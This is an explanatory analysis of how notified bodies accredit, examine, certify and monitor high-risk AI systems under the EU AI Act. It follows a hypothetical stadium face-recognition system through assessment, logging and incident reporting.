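The Commission's NANDO database is the official list of notified bodies, and accreditation alone does not add an organisation to it. DEKRA and BSI announced accreditations for biometric AI in March 2026, but neither mentioned a notification. The announcements show that at least two organisations had been accredited, but not how many bodies member states had designated by December 2026. Anyone who needs that number, or an assessor, has to check the current NANDO entries and their codes.

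Designation started late partly because member states were late to appoint notifying authorities, and an assessor cannot apply in a country that has none. The deadline for naming them was 2 August 2025, but a week before it most member states were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of national arrangements. Some had not announced their choice, and others had not yet put it into law.

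Accreditation adds to the delay. New accreditations took 11 months on average in 2025, according to RvA's *Optimization of our services*. Extensions for existing clients took six months, up from five the year before, which RvA attributed to staff departures. A trial in which clients announced their extension requests early reduced the average to 87 days, but only 12 clients had used it. These figures cover Dutch accreditation in all fields, and a first application for AI could take longer because the accreditor also has to find people who understand the subject.

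Organisations also have commercial reasons to wait, because no provider has to buy an assessment yet and demand for biometric assessments may fall once standards are finished. RvA normally removes an activity from an accreditation if the organisation has not performed it for two years. A company could therefore hire biometrics experts, obtain accreditation and then lose it for lack of clients, unless it could prove its competence in another way.

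Team-NB, the association of medical device assessors, has repeatedly warned about assessment capacity. In October 2025, it told the Commission that a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices could "massively hinder" the Act (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). Its members had already been through a similar round of designations under the medical device regulations.

After the Council and Parliament agreed on the 2026 amendment, Team-NB argued that one extra year for products was too little because legislators had left almost two years largely unused. In *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, it estimated that designation could begin in early 2027 if legislators acted quickly, since EU and national implementing acts had to come first. Authorities would then have to designate the assessors, and the assessors would have to examine every AI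 medical device that needs a certificate, all in less than two years.

Team-NB speaks for companies that would bear the cost of a new designation, so it has an interest in a simpler procedure. The temporary power for existing bodies also addresses part of its complaint, if that power lasts beyond January 2028. But its point about sequence still holds, because assessors cannot begin much of their work until they have permission, while all manufacturers face the same deadline. If designations come late, applications will pile up shortly before August 2028.

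### Monitoring and withdrawal

After designation, both the accreditor and the notifying authority monitor the body. RvA works in four-year cycles, each with three surveillance assessments and a full reassessment. Its staff examine the main office each time and visit it in person at least every two years. They also read a sample of files and observe a sample of the work. RvA can do an extra assessment if a complaint or a publication raises doubts about the body. A journalist who found several badly assessed systems could therefore prompt a check, though RvA decides whether to investigate.

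RvA can suspend a certifier's accreditation if, for instance, the certifier misled the assessors or failed to correct a serious fault. A suspension can last up to six months, or up to a year in exceptional cases. During that time the certifier may not issue new certificates but must continue to supervise its existing ones. RvA publishes suspensions and withdrawals on its website and informs the authority that designated the certifier.

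Losing accreditation does not automatically end a designation. Under Article 36, a notifying authority that has reason to believe a body no longer meets the requirements must investigate and hear the body's side. It can then restrict the designation to certain systems, suspend it or withdraw it. If it does any of these, the body must tell the providers concerned within ten days.

The authority must also assess the effect on the body's certificates and have the body suspend or withdraw any it should not have issued. Other certificates can remain valid for nine months after the body's designation is withdrawn if the competent authority in the provider's country confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. This protects customers from losing a sound product because its assessor lost its designation, but it depends on another body having time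 to take over. If the EU had only two or three bodies for biometric systems, losing one could leave the others with more files than they could review.

A certificate from any member state is valid throughout the EU, so a lenient authority in one country affects people in all the others. The Commission can itself investigate a body's competence under Article 37 and ask the member state to act. If the member state fails to act, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation.

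### When the Commission appoints the assessor

If a system that the AI Office supervises needs a third-party assessment, Article 75(1e) requires the provider to apply to the Commission instead of choosing a notified body. For example, a company that built emotion recognition software on its own general-purpose model would have to do this if it had not fully applied harmonised standards.

The provider pays the notified body that the Commission appoints. If the body does the work badly, the Commission can withdraw the task immediately. The AI Office's remit over systems built on a company's own model excludes AI in Annex I products, so the procedure will mostly concern biometric systems.

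### Who chooses and pays the assessor

In ordinary certification, the provider chooses the notified body and pays it. Critics object that this gives the body a reason to be lenient. A provider that expects difficult questions from one body can go to another, and the body that certifies its system can expect further income from follow-up audits, renewals and the provider's next product. Even without corruption, a body may accept a weak explanation of a test result because asking for new tests would delay an important client.

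Defenders of the arrangement can argue that providers should pay to have their risky systems checked, since they profit from selling them. Competition may also attract more assessors to a field that has too few. And a notified body has a strong reason not to be lenient, because it would lose every client in that field if its designation were withdrawn. This incentive is strongest for a body with many clients. In a small market such as biometric AI, one large company might provide most of a body's income, and losing that company could seem a more immediate danger than an investigation.

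The Act makes it harder for a provider to seek out a lenient assessor. A provider applying under Annex VII must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must inform each other when they refuse a certificate. These rules cover formal applications and do not prevent a provider from asking several bodies in advance how long an assessment would take and what evidence they would expect, then choosing the least demanding.

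Article 31 allows assessors to charge for the assessment but bars other financial ties, such as a stake in the product or paid advice on how to design it. The 2008 template for EU product law also prohibits assessors from linking staff pay to the number or results of their assessments. Article 31 does not repeat this rule, although its general duty of impartiality could support a similar one.

Supervisors can detect leniency only if they examine the right files. An accreditor that reads a sample may notice missing tests or unexplained conclusions, but a poor judgement in a well-organised file is harder to find. Accreditors also supervise their own customers. RvA describes itself as both a regulator and a service provider, and has acknowledged that these are "two roles that do not always seem to sit well together". In its 2025 customer surveys, a quarter of respondents felt that it did not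 adequately represent their interests as customers. That may be a good sign, since an accreditor that satisfied all the organisations it supervises would probably be too lenient. However, the surveys had response rates of 32% and 26%, so they are weak evidence either way.

The Act contains two alternatives to having providers choose and pay their assessor. For some police and migration systems, a public authority acts as the notified body, which removes the commercial relationship. For systems under the AI Office, the provider still pays, but the Commission entrusts the work to the assessor. Extending the second approach to all biometric systems would weaken assessors' incentive to please clients without moving the cost to taxpayers. However, it would require an authority with enough staff to allocate the work and judge its quality, and many countries have struggled to set up their authorities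 at all.

Even an assessor with no reason to favour the provider does not represent the people on whom the system is used. The supporter at the stadium gate is not a party to the contract between the provider and the notified body, and she has no say in which risks the assessor examines most closely. Article 31 requires the notified body to have liability insurance, but whether she could claim compensation from that body would depend largely on national law, as it did for patients in the breast-implant litigation.

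## How the assessor examines a system and what it may see

Once the stadium company has hired a notified body, both follow the procedure in Annex VII of the Act. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the notified body audits the company's quality management system and examines the technical documentation of the particular AI system the company wants to sell. The company has to pass both parts. The annex sets no deadline for the assessment and no minimum number of tests, and leaves most of the method to the notified body's judgement.

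No provider has to go through this procedure yet, so the best evidence on how it might work comes from researchers who have tried similar checks.

### The two applications

The company files a separate application for each part. The application for the quality management system must list every AI system the company develops under that system and include the technical documentation for each. If the company also makes emotion recognition software under the same quality system, it has to send that software's documentation too. An assessor who compares the two products' documentation might notice that the company tested one on far fewer faces than the other.

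The other application concerns the stadium software alone. It contains the technical documentation that the assessor will examine in detail.

### Auditing the quality management system

Article 17 lists thirteen aspects that a quality management system must cover, including design, testing, data management, risk management, incident reporting and record-keeping. The company must set out who is responsible for each of them. Where harmonised standards are missing or the company does not fully apply them, it must explain how else it will meet the requirements.

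Suppose the company's procedures require staff to measure false matches again before they release a new version. The auditor can pick an earlier version and ask for the test report, the name of the person who approved the release and, if the results got worse, a record of what staff did about it. If the company can produce the procedure but no records, its staff probably do not follow it.

Before a young company's first sale, the auditor may have little more to examine than written procedures and the records of a single development project. Jacobs and colleagues argue that only observation over time can establish whether an organisation follows the processes it has described, which is one reason the notified body returns for further audits after certification.

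If the company follows EN 18286, the presumption of conformity makes this part of the work easier, but the auditor still has to check that the company applies the standard. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international AI management standard published in December 2023, does not have the same legal effect. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI and contains no technical specification for an individual system.

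A small provider may have simpler procedures, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires it to keep the rigour needed for its systems to comply. The notified body then sends the provider its conclusions and a reasoned decision. A favourable decision is evidence of how the provider works, and only indirect evidence of how well its software recognises faces.

### Reading the technical documentation

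Annex IV sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The company must state the system's intended purpose, its version and the hardware it runs on. It must describe how it built the system, where the training data came from, and how the data were selected and labelled. Test reports must be dated and signed by the person responsible. The company must also report accuracy for the specific groups of people the system is meant to be used on, explain why its performance measures are suitable, and include its plan for monitoring the system after sale.

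The assessor compares this file with the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. For the stadium system, the comparison might raise questions like these:

| Requirement | What the assessor reads | A question for the stadium company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The risk management system and the foreseeable harms | What happens if a club sets the software to accept weaker matches? |
| Data (Article 10) | The origin, selection, labelling and main features of the data | Do the images include older faces, darker skin and floodlit winter evenings? |
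| Technical documentation (Article 11) | The file as a whole | Does it describe the version that the company will sell? |
| Logging (Article 12) | The description of how the system records events | Does the log keep the image behind each match and identify the list in use? |
| Transparency (Article 13) | The instructions for the deployer | Do they explain what the match threshold does? |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | The oversight measures and the reasons for them | Can two people check a match while a queue is waiting? |
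| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Test reports, performance measures and security measures | How often does the software raise a false alert with a list as long as a real club's? |

The last question shows why the assessor has to read the test conditions as well as the result. Suppose the company measured one false alert per 10,000 faces with a list of 200 photographs. The software compares each face with every photograph on the list. If the chance of error in a single comparison stays the same, a list five times as long produces about five times as many false alerts. A club with 1,000 banned supporters would get one false alert per 2,000 faces, or about 20 instead of four at a match with 40,000 spectators.

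An assessor would miss this by looking only at the headline rate. After comparing the test with the intended purpose, the assessor could ask for a new test with a longer list or make a maximum list length a condition of the certificate.

### How far the assessor's access goes

The technical documentation is the company's own account of its system. Annex VII gives the assessor several ways to check that account, arranged like a ladder, with the strictest conditions at the top:

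| What the assessor may use | Legal condition | In the stadium case |
|---|---|---|
| The technical documentation | None, since the company submits it with the application | Test reports and descriptions of the data |
| The training, validation and test data (point 4.3) | "Where relevant, and limited to what is necessary to fulfil its tasks" | The face images and their labels |
| Further evidence or tests from the provider (point 4.4) | "so as to enable a proper assessment" | A repeat of the false-alert test with a longer list |
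| The assessor's own tests (point 4.4) | If "not satisfied with the tests carried out by the provider" | A run of the software on images that the assessor has chosen |
| The training and trained models, with relevant parameters (point 4.5) | "after all other reasonable means to verify conformity have been exhausted" and proved insufficient, and "upon a reasoned request" | The numerical values inside the face-matching model |

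#### Data

The assessor can examine the data through a remote connection, subject to security safeguards. The company then keeps its face images on its own servers, while the assessor counts, searches and samples them. This reduces the risk of a leak, but the assessor has to make sure that these are the data sets the company really used.

Access is harder to arrange for the data that reveal discrimination. To check whether its software makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups than others, the company may need to record the ethnic origin of people in its test images. The rules on such sensitive data, which moved from Article 10 to Article 4a in July 2026, allow providers to process them only under strict conditions. Other parties may not access the data, and the provider must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

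Read literally, these conditions could prevent the notified body from seeing the labels it needs, or leave it nothing to examine. But Annex VII grants the notified body "full access" to the data sets, and neither provision refers to the other. To work around this, the company could run the analysis under the assessor's supervision and disclose only the error rate for each group, but the assessor would then have to trust the company's labels.

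#### Tests

Under point 4.4, a notified body that is not satisfied with the company's tests must carry out its own, but only "as appropriate". If the company's reports do satisfy the notified body, it does not have to test anything, so it could certify the stadium software without running it.

There are practical reasons for this rule. The company knows its product best and has already paid for a large test. To repeat the test, the assessor would need thousands of face images that the company has never seen and a legal basis for using them. The rule's weakness is that the assessor has to judge the system from documents, and some faults become visible only when someone runs the software.

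#### The model itself

An assessor with access to a face recognition model's parameters can calculate which small changes to an image would most affect the match score. The assessor can then search efficiently for a printed pattern or a pair of glasses that makes the software mistake one person for another. Without the parameters, the assessor would have to look for such weaknesses largely by trial and error.

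The company has good reason to guard these values, because anyone who copied them would have the core of its product. Point 4.5 makes access subject to EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets. Allowing access only as a last resort is reasonable for checking accuracy, which an assessor can measure from the software's outputs, but it is harder to defend for security, because the assessor must first try every other reasonable method while its client waits. The annex does not specify who decides whether a request is justified. If the company refuses, the notified body cannot force it to hand over the model but can decline to certify the system.

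The stadium company might not have the parameters, because it may have bought the face-matching model from another firm. The Act's amended Article 25 requires a written agreement between the two, covering the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The notified body has no contract with the supplier, so a badly drafted agreement could block its access to the parameters after other ways of examining the system have failed.

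### What the assessor does not see

The assessor examines the software before the club starts using it, so there is no log from the gate yet. The assessor can judge whether the instructions warn against a badly kept list, poorly placed cameras or a low match threshold, but cannot know which choices the club will make.

Annex VII does not entitle the notified body to records from deployers, even where they exist. An earlier version of the software might have been running at other grounds for years. The assessor could ask the company for complaints and error reports from those grounds as further evidence under point 4.4, but it would receive only what the clubs had passed on to the company.

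A trial before sale could partly fill this gap. Article 60 allows providers to test Annex III systems in real conditions, alone or with a future customer, and the July 2026 amendment extended this to AI in Section A products. Participants must normally give informed consent, so a club could more easily try the software on a few hundred volunteers than on a Saturday crowd. The volunteers would know about the cameras and might look straight at them, which would make the software's task easier.

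Annex VII does not mention source code either, although the Act expressly allows market surveillance authorities to obtain it under certain conditions. A notified body could ask for parts of the code as further evidence, and the company could dispute whether the body needs them.

### A trial with emotion recognition software

Autischer and colleagues went through a complete assessment of a system they had rebuilt themselves. The system came from RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam records viewers' facial expressions and the film changes according to the emotions the software detects. They used the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a detailed questionnaire covering fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They examined reliability and fairness but did not have time for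 other relevant areas.

The original software was no longer in active development, so they built a copy that behaved as much like it as possible. The copy classified faces as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise. It was right in 54% of cases, which is modest but about twice the rate of random guessing.

Further tests showed that the model was almost as uncertain as if it had no information, which the accuracy figure did not show. The model assigns a probability to each of four emotions, so with no information it would assign 25% to each. Its confidence was only about 27%, even when its answer was correct. The researchers also measured entropy, which is highest when a model assigns every answer the same probability. It was 1.38, and the maximum for four answers is about 1.39.

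From this they conclude that the model was unreliable and that an assessor who relied on the documented accuracy could have missed it. The first conclusion is weaker, because they trained the model with a method that ignores the overall size of its scores, so the low confidence may partly reflect how the scores were scaled. Low confidence would still cause trouble in a system that acts only on scores above a threshold, as the stadium software does, because strong and weak matches would have almost the same scores.

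#### Improving the system

The researchers then built a larger model, added a third collection of images and labelled each image by gender, race and age group. Accuracy on the test images rose to 68%, above the minimum of 60% that they applied. It differed between groups:

| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Women | 69.8% |
| Men | 66.2% |
| Faces labelled Caucasian | nearly 70% |
| Faces labelled Asian | 67% |
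| Faces labelled African-American | 62% |
| People under 70 | above 68% in each age group |
| People aged 70 and over | 45.6% |

They concluded that the system met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. They had found no additional training images of people over 70, and argued that older people were not the installation's main audience. They added that in other settings a provider would have to solve this problem before certification.

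The same result can therefore pass or fail depending on the intended purpose, which the provider writes. In an art installation, a wrong guess leads to a different film scene. A stadium admits people of all ages, so an assessor should not accept software that works much worse for older visitors.

An outside assessor would also have questioned the demographic labels, which the researchers created with software called FairFace. Mistakes in those labels could have distorted the comparison between groups. Another question would have been why the researchers counted the rise in confidence from 27% to 79% as an improvement. If 79% is an average over all answers, the new model's confidence is too high, because only 68% of its answers are correct.

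The study acknowledges that assessing one's own system differs from independent certification, and that the Fraunhofer catalogue cannot replace harmonised standards or the Act's own procedure. It is useful here mainly because it compares reading a file with testing a system. The documentation contained correct accuracy figures but gave no indication of the low confidence.

### Turning legal requirements into tests

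A notified body needs a list of checks that covers the whole Act. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides the Act's obligations into 11 requirements, then into 48 narrower ones, and assigns 66 verification activities to them. The paper calls an activity a test if it measures how the system behaves, and a control if it concerns procedures, documents or safeguards.

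Article 15, for instance, leads to a narrower requirement on accuracy and uncertainty. The assessor tests this requirement with a calibration check, which compares the model's confidence with its actual performance. When a calibrated model is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. The check would have shown that the original emotion model was far less confident than it was accurate, and it would also have raised doubts about the improved one.

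Only 13 of the 66 activities are tests, and the other 53 are controls. In several of the 13, the assessor only checks whether somebody has already tested the system. For stress testing, the assessor checks whether the system has been exposed to extreme loads or unusual cases. None of the activities requires the assessor to make a new measurement of the system's error rate.

Many of the Act's requirements concern procedures, so a long list of controls is partly justified. An assessor can't find out by running the software whether the company has assigned responsibility for incident reports. Buscemi and colleagues also say their list is neither exhaustive nor prescriptive. But a notified body that gave each item equal time would spend four-fifths of its effort on how the company works.

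The researchers tried the list on software that the Swedish vehicle manufacturer Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on the networks inside vehicles. Some entries in their results describe finished work, such as tests with heavy simulated traffic and artificial attacks. Others are still instructions, such as to provide a simpler fallback mode or to supply the detection rate. The case study contains no measured detection rates and no verdict. It shows that the list can organise an assessment, but two assessors using it could still reach opposite decisions.

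#### Deciding what result is good enough

The disagreement would probably be about thresholds, because an assessor can learn from a list to compare error rates between groups, but not how large a difference is acceptable. Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, propose a file format in which the provider records each threshold and the reason for it. Their software then checks the data and the model against these thresholds during development and saves the results. The lead author works for Venturalítica, the company that publishes the software, and so has a commercial interest in the approach.

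The researchers tried it on a model that predicts credit risk from 1,000 loan records, with five checks. Four passed. The fifth compared the rates of a given outcome for two age groups in the training data, using a ratio that equals 1 when the rates are the same. The result was 0.286, below the minimum of 0.50, so the software automatically recorded an open problem. The researchers had corrected the model only for gender, and they write that a further round of work would have to address age before the system went on the market.

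Such a record would help a notified body because it preserves failures as well as successes and makes it harder for a company to quietly change a threshold after seeing the result. The assessor would still have to judge whether 0.50 was a sensible minimum.

### The decision

If the stadium software meets the requirements, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". The certificate contains the company's name and address, the conclusions of the examination, any conditions for its validity and the data needed to identify the system, according to the European Commission's text of point 4.6. The certificate and its annexes must contain all relevant information for evaluating the system's conformity and, where applicable, for controlling the system while it is in use.

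Annex VII provides no template, so certificates could vary greatly in detail. A useful certificate for the stadium would state the software version, the lowest match threshold a club may choose, the longest list it may load and the lighting used in the tests. If the certificate mentioned only face recognition for sports grounds, an authority could not later use it to check whether a club had stayed within the conditions the assessor examined.

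Article 44 limits the certificate's validity to four years for Annex III systems and five years for AI in Annex I products. A notified body can choose a shorter period. The provider can ask for extensions, each with the same maximum, but the notified body must reassess the system first. Four years is a long time for frequently updated software, so the certificate's value depends heavily on how the provider and the notified body handle changes.

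The amended Article 43(3) does not extend the rules on a certificate's contents to AI in Section A products. Lift law therefore determines the form of the certificate for the camera that controls lift doors.

#### Refusal and retraining

If the system does not meet the requirements, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. The company can then correct the fault and apply again. Some faults are quick to fix. For example, if the instructions don't explain the match threshold, the company can rewrite them without changing the software.

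The rule is stricter if the training data are at fault, including for AI in Section A products. Suppose the company trained its model on too few images of women with dark skin and the software confuses them more often. The company must retrain the system before it applies for a new assessment, and the refusal must explain what was wrong with the data. A warning in the instructions would not be enough. Retraining produces a different model, so the company has to repeat its earlier tests, including those with good results.

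As worded, this rule covers only the data used to train the system. If the training images were adequate but the test images were too few or too easy, the company could collect a better test set and try again with the same model. An assessor therefore has to distinguish poor test data from poor training data, because the first may take the company a few weeks to fix, while the second may require it to redo a large part of its development work.

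#### Appeal

Article 44 requires an appeal procedure against a notified body's decisions, including those on certificates it has issued, but does not specify who hears the appeal. A certifier accredited under ISO/IEC 17065 must have its own appeals process, in which people who did not work on the original assessment make or approve the decision on the appeal.

The Act also does not say who may appeal. A company would rarely challenge a certificate it had asked for, except over the conditions. The Act's reference to issued certificates could therefore support an argument that other people, such as the supporter at the gate, may challenge them too. She would first have to find out what the certificate covers and why the assessor granted it.

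### Where an examination can go wrong

Unrepresentative test data are among the easiest faults to miss, because the results look good. The assessor should find the number of test images for each relevant group in the technical documentation, along with a description of how the company obtained them. Missing numbers are a warning, as with the original emotion recognition data, which had no information on age, race or gender, so nobody could have checked whether the model worked equally well for everyone.

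Large differences between data sets are another sign. The original emotion model was right 61% of the time on one collection, mostly posed expressions recorded in a laboratory, and 51% on the other. A company that tested only on the first would have reported only the higher figure. For the stadium software, the assessor should ask for separate results from photographs of people facing the camera and from video of a moving queue.

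The company may also test one version and sell another. Staff might fix a fault after the final test, or shrink the model so that it runs on cheaper cameras. The test report in the file would then have an earlier date or a different version number than the product. Autischer and colleagues were unusually open about a similar problem. They assessed a rebuilt model and acknowledge that it may not behave exactly like the original in every case, so their favourable result does not extend to the software that first ran in the installation.

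Version numbers are weak evidence, because a company can change software without changing the number. The tool from Cilla Ugarte and colleagues also records a hash of the test data and the trained model. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. An assessor can check whether the finished product contains the model it examined by comparing the hashes of the two models. The comparison would not reveal a change outside the model, such as a lower match threshold, unless the company included its settings in the hash.

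An assessor can find some errors by repeating the arithmetic. In the credit scoring trial, the reported gender ratio was 0.818, just above the minimum of 0.80. But the breakdown by group gives rates of 27.68% for men and 35.16% for women, a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. The two figures may describe different data or outcomes, and an assessor would have to find out before accepting the pass. The emotion recognition study has a smaller discrepancy. It describes 20,940 original images, with 16,962 used for training and 3,620 for validation, which leaves 358 without an assigned use. A separate test set could account for them.

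Finally, the assessor may rely entirely on the company's tests. Its file would then contain the company's reports and perhaps some comments on them, but no test plan, data or results of its own. The Act allows this if the assessor is satisfied with the company's tests, so such a file does not prove that the assessor did its job badly. An accreditor or notifying authority that reviews the file should look for an explanation of why the company's tests were sufficient, and for signs that the assessor checked at least some of the individual results behind the averages. Rerunning the software on a random sample of the company's own test images would take little work. It would expose copied, mistaken or invented results, but it could not make up for a test that was too easy.

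## What is checked and recorded after the certificate is issued

After certifying the stadium software, the notified body continues to audit the company. Information about how the software performs in use comes mainly from its logs, the company's monitoring and reports of serious incidents. The company and the club hold most of these records.

### Follow-up audits

Under point 5 of Annex VII, the notified body must audit the company periodically to check that it still follows the approved quality management system. The company must let auditors into the premises where it designs, develops and tests its AI systems, and share all necessary information. The notified body sends the company a report after each audit, but the annex does not require anyone to publish it or show it to the clubs that use the software.

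Auditors can check that the company has tested the updates it released since their last visit. They can also read clubs' complaints and ask who investigated them. Annex VII doesn't set an interval between audits, but the Medical Devices Regulation requires an audit at least every 12 months and an unannounced one at least every five years.

The audits do not extend to the stadium. The right of access covers only the provider's design, development and testing sites, and the club has no contract with the notified body. EN 18286, the finished standard for quality systems, also covers only organisations that provide AI systems, according to the scope of its draft, *prEN 18286*. If the company hosts the software, it may hold logs from the gate, and an auditor could ask to see them. If the club runs the software on its own computers, the auditor will see only what the club has sent to the company.

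During an audit, the notified body may also retest certified systems, even if it is satisfied with the company's own tests. Before certification, it may run tests only if it is dissatisfied with the company's. Repeating the original false-match test on the current version would show whether updates had made the software worse, but not whether one club had lowered its match threshold.

Checking how a system performs on a small group of people can require a very large sample. In *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), deVadoss calculates that if a group makes up 1% of cases, a random sample must be 100 times as large as the number of cases needed from that group. An auditor who wanted 1,000 images of people over 80 from random stadium footage might therefore need 100,000 images, if they made up 1% of the people shown. A collection already sorted by age would avoid this problem if it contained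 enough images of older people.

Under Article 44, if the notified body finds that the software no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the company corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets.

### What the logs contain

Every high-risk system must be able to keep logs, even if no notified body has examined it, as with the CV-ranking software. Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) reproduces the general rule, which requires that the system be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system's operation.

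For most systems, Article 12 does not list the events that must be logged. The maker of the CV software could record every applicant's score, or could argue that recording only the time of each ranking and the software version was enough. A rejected applicant who suspected discrimination would need the scores.

The rule is more specific for remote biometric identification. According to paragraph 3, reprinted on a compliance website's *Article 12* page, the log must be able to record at least:

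- when each period of use started and ended
- the reference database against which the system checked the input
- the input data for which a search led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

The Act requires the items on this list only for remote biometric identification. Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished company compliance page, wrongly presents similar items as the minimum for all high-risk systems.

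In the supporter's case, the log should contain the image that produced the match and the names of the people who confirmed it. If only one steward checked the match, the log might show a single name, which would suggest the club ignored the two-person rule in Article 14. The list does not expressly mention the match score, the threshold or the software version. There is a good argument that the log must still record changes to the threshold, because Article 12 covers events relevant to identifying a substantial modification.

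It is also unclear how much of the reference database the log has to preserve. Suppose the club had attached the wrong photograph to a banned person's name and corrected it on Monday. A log entry that gave only the list's name would not reveal the mistake. A copy of Saturday's list would, but it would also preserve sensitive data about everyone on it.

The log does not identify false matches either. The software records each match, but a person has to compare the two photographs and write down that they show different people. Otherwise, the supporter's case looks the same in the log as the correct identification of a banned man.

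Even a complete set of false matches would not show whether the software discriminated. Suppose the log contained six false matches of women with dark skin and six of men with light skin. If far fewer dark-skinned women than light-skinned men had passed the cameras, the error rate for the women would be much higher. The Act does not require the club to keep images of people who did not match, so an investigator would have to estimate the make-up of the crowd in some other way. This limit is reasonable, because keeping every face would mean storing biometric data about tens of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. But as a result, the log may also contain no images of banned people whom the software missed.

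### How long the logs last and who can change them

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the provider must keep logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. The number of copies therefore depends on how the system is set up. If the company hosts the software and gives the club access to the logs, both may have to keep them. If the software runs entirely on the club's computers, the club may hold the only copy.

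Six months is a minimum, and disputes about bans can last a season, so one could argue that a stadium should keep its logs for at least that long. However, the minimum does not apply where other laws, particularly data protection law, provide otherwise. A club might conclude that it had to delete the facial data of a wrongly identified visitor sooner, which would protect her privacy but could also destroy her best evidence of the error.

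Articles 12 and 19 do not require logs to be tamper-evident, meaning that someone other than the keeper could detect a later change or deletion. An employee with administrator rights might be able to remove an entry without leaving a trace. Article 15 requires protection against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, but that rule is mainly aimed at attackers, and the club controls its own log. An employee who falsified a record could face legal consequences only if someone discovered it.

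Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade evidence from 0 to 3 according to who could have altered it undetected. They developed the scale for audits of AI agents, but it also works for the stadium log:

| Grade | Kind of evidence | Stadium equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own account of what it did | An explanation that the software generates afterwards |
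| 1 | A log that the system cannot alter but its operator can | An ordinary log on the club's or company's server |
| 2 | A record in which an outside witness makes later changes detectable | A log whose state someone outside the club and company has confirmed |
| 3 | A record protected against fabrication from the moment of its creation | A log produced in a protected computing environment that outsiders can verify |

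A log at grade 1 could satisfy the wording of Article 12, but a higher grade would not make the log more complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a register that took digital fingerprints of web pages but stopped reading some pages at about eight megabytes. Those fingerprints were correct but covered only the beginning of each page. Similarly, a perfectly protected stadium log could accurately record every match and still contain nothing about the people the software failed to recognise.

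The draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, could settle some of these questions, for instance by specifying which settings a system should record. If a biometric provider chose another way to meet Article 12, its notified body would have to judge whether the logging was adequate.

### Monitoring by the provider

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its system's performance throughout the system's life, to check whether the system still complies. Much of this data has to come from deployers. Under Article 26(5), the club must monitor the software according to the company's instructions and, where relevant, inform the company.

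The provider describes its approach in a monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. Under a good plan for the stadium software, the company might ask each club for a monthly count of alerts and confirmed false matches, along with its current threshold and the length of its list. The company could then notice if false matches at one ground tripled after a change in settings. A plan that relied on complaints would miss most errors, because many people who are turned away will not know that software was involved.

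The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans by February 2026. The July 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. According to the recitals, providers should have more flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisation. That is reasonable for products as different as lifts and exam software. But two face recognition companies could count false matches differently, which would make it hard for an authority to compare them.

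The notified body can examine the plan before certification and check during later audits that the company follows it. Self-assessed systems have no such routine check.

### Reports of serious incidents

Providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. The definition, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers normally have 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or the most widespread breaches.

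The Article 73 reporting duty formally began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page, and the July amendment did not postpone it. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so providers do not have to report anything under it before then.

The European Commission has drafted guidance and a form for reporting serious incidents, and invited comments until 7 November 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*). Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, 2025). Under the draft, incidents and malfunctions can include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy (Hunton, *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*).

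A false match at the gate could therefore count as a malfunction, but the company has to report it only if it leads to one of the harms in the definition. Missing a football game is unlikely to seriously harm the supporter's health or property. The company might have to report if the software breached anti-discrimination law, for instance because it misidentified women with dark skin far more often than other visitors. One refusal would not normally reveal such a pattern, and the logs do not record skin colour.

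If the club identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the company, and then the authority. After the company reports the incident, it must investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects evidence, but only once someone has recognised the event as a serious incident.

Providers of systems that the AI Office supervises report to that office instead. It then passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If one of these systems, made by an Irish company, caused harm in Portugal, the AI Office would pass the report to the Irish authority under Article 75(1a), which does not expressly require it to inform the Portuguese one.

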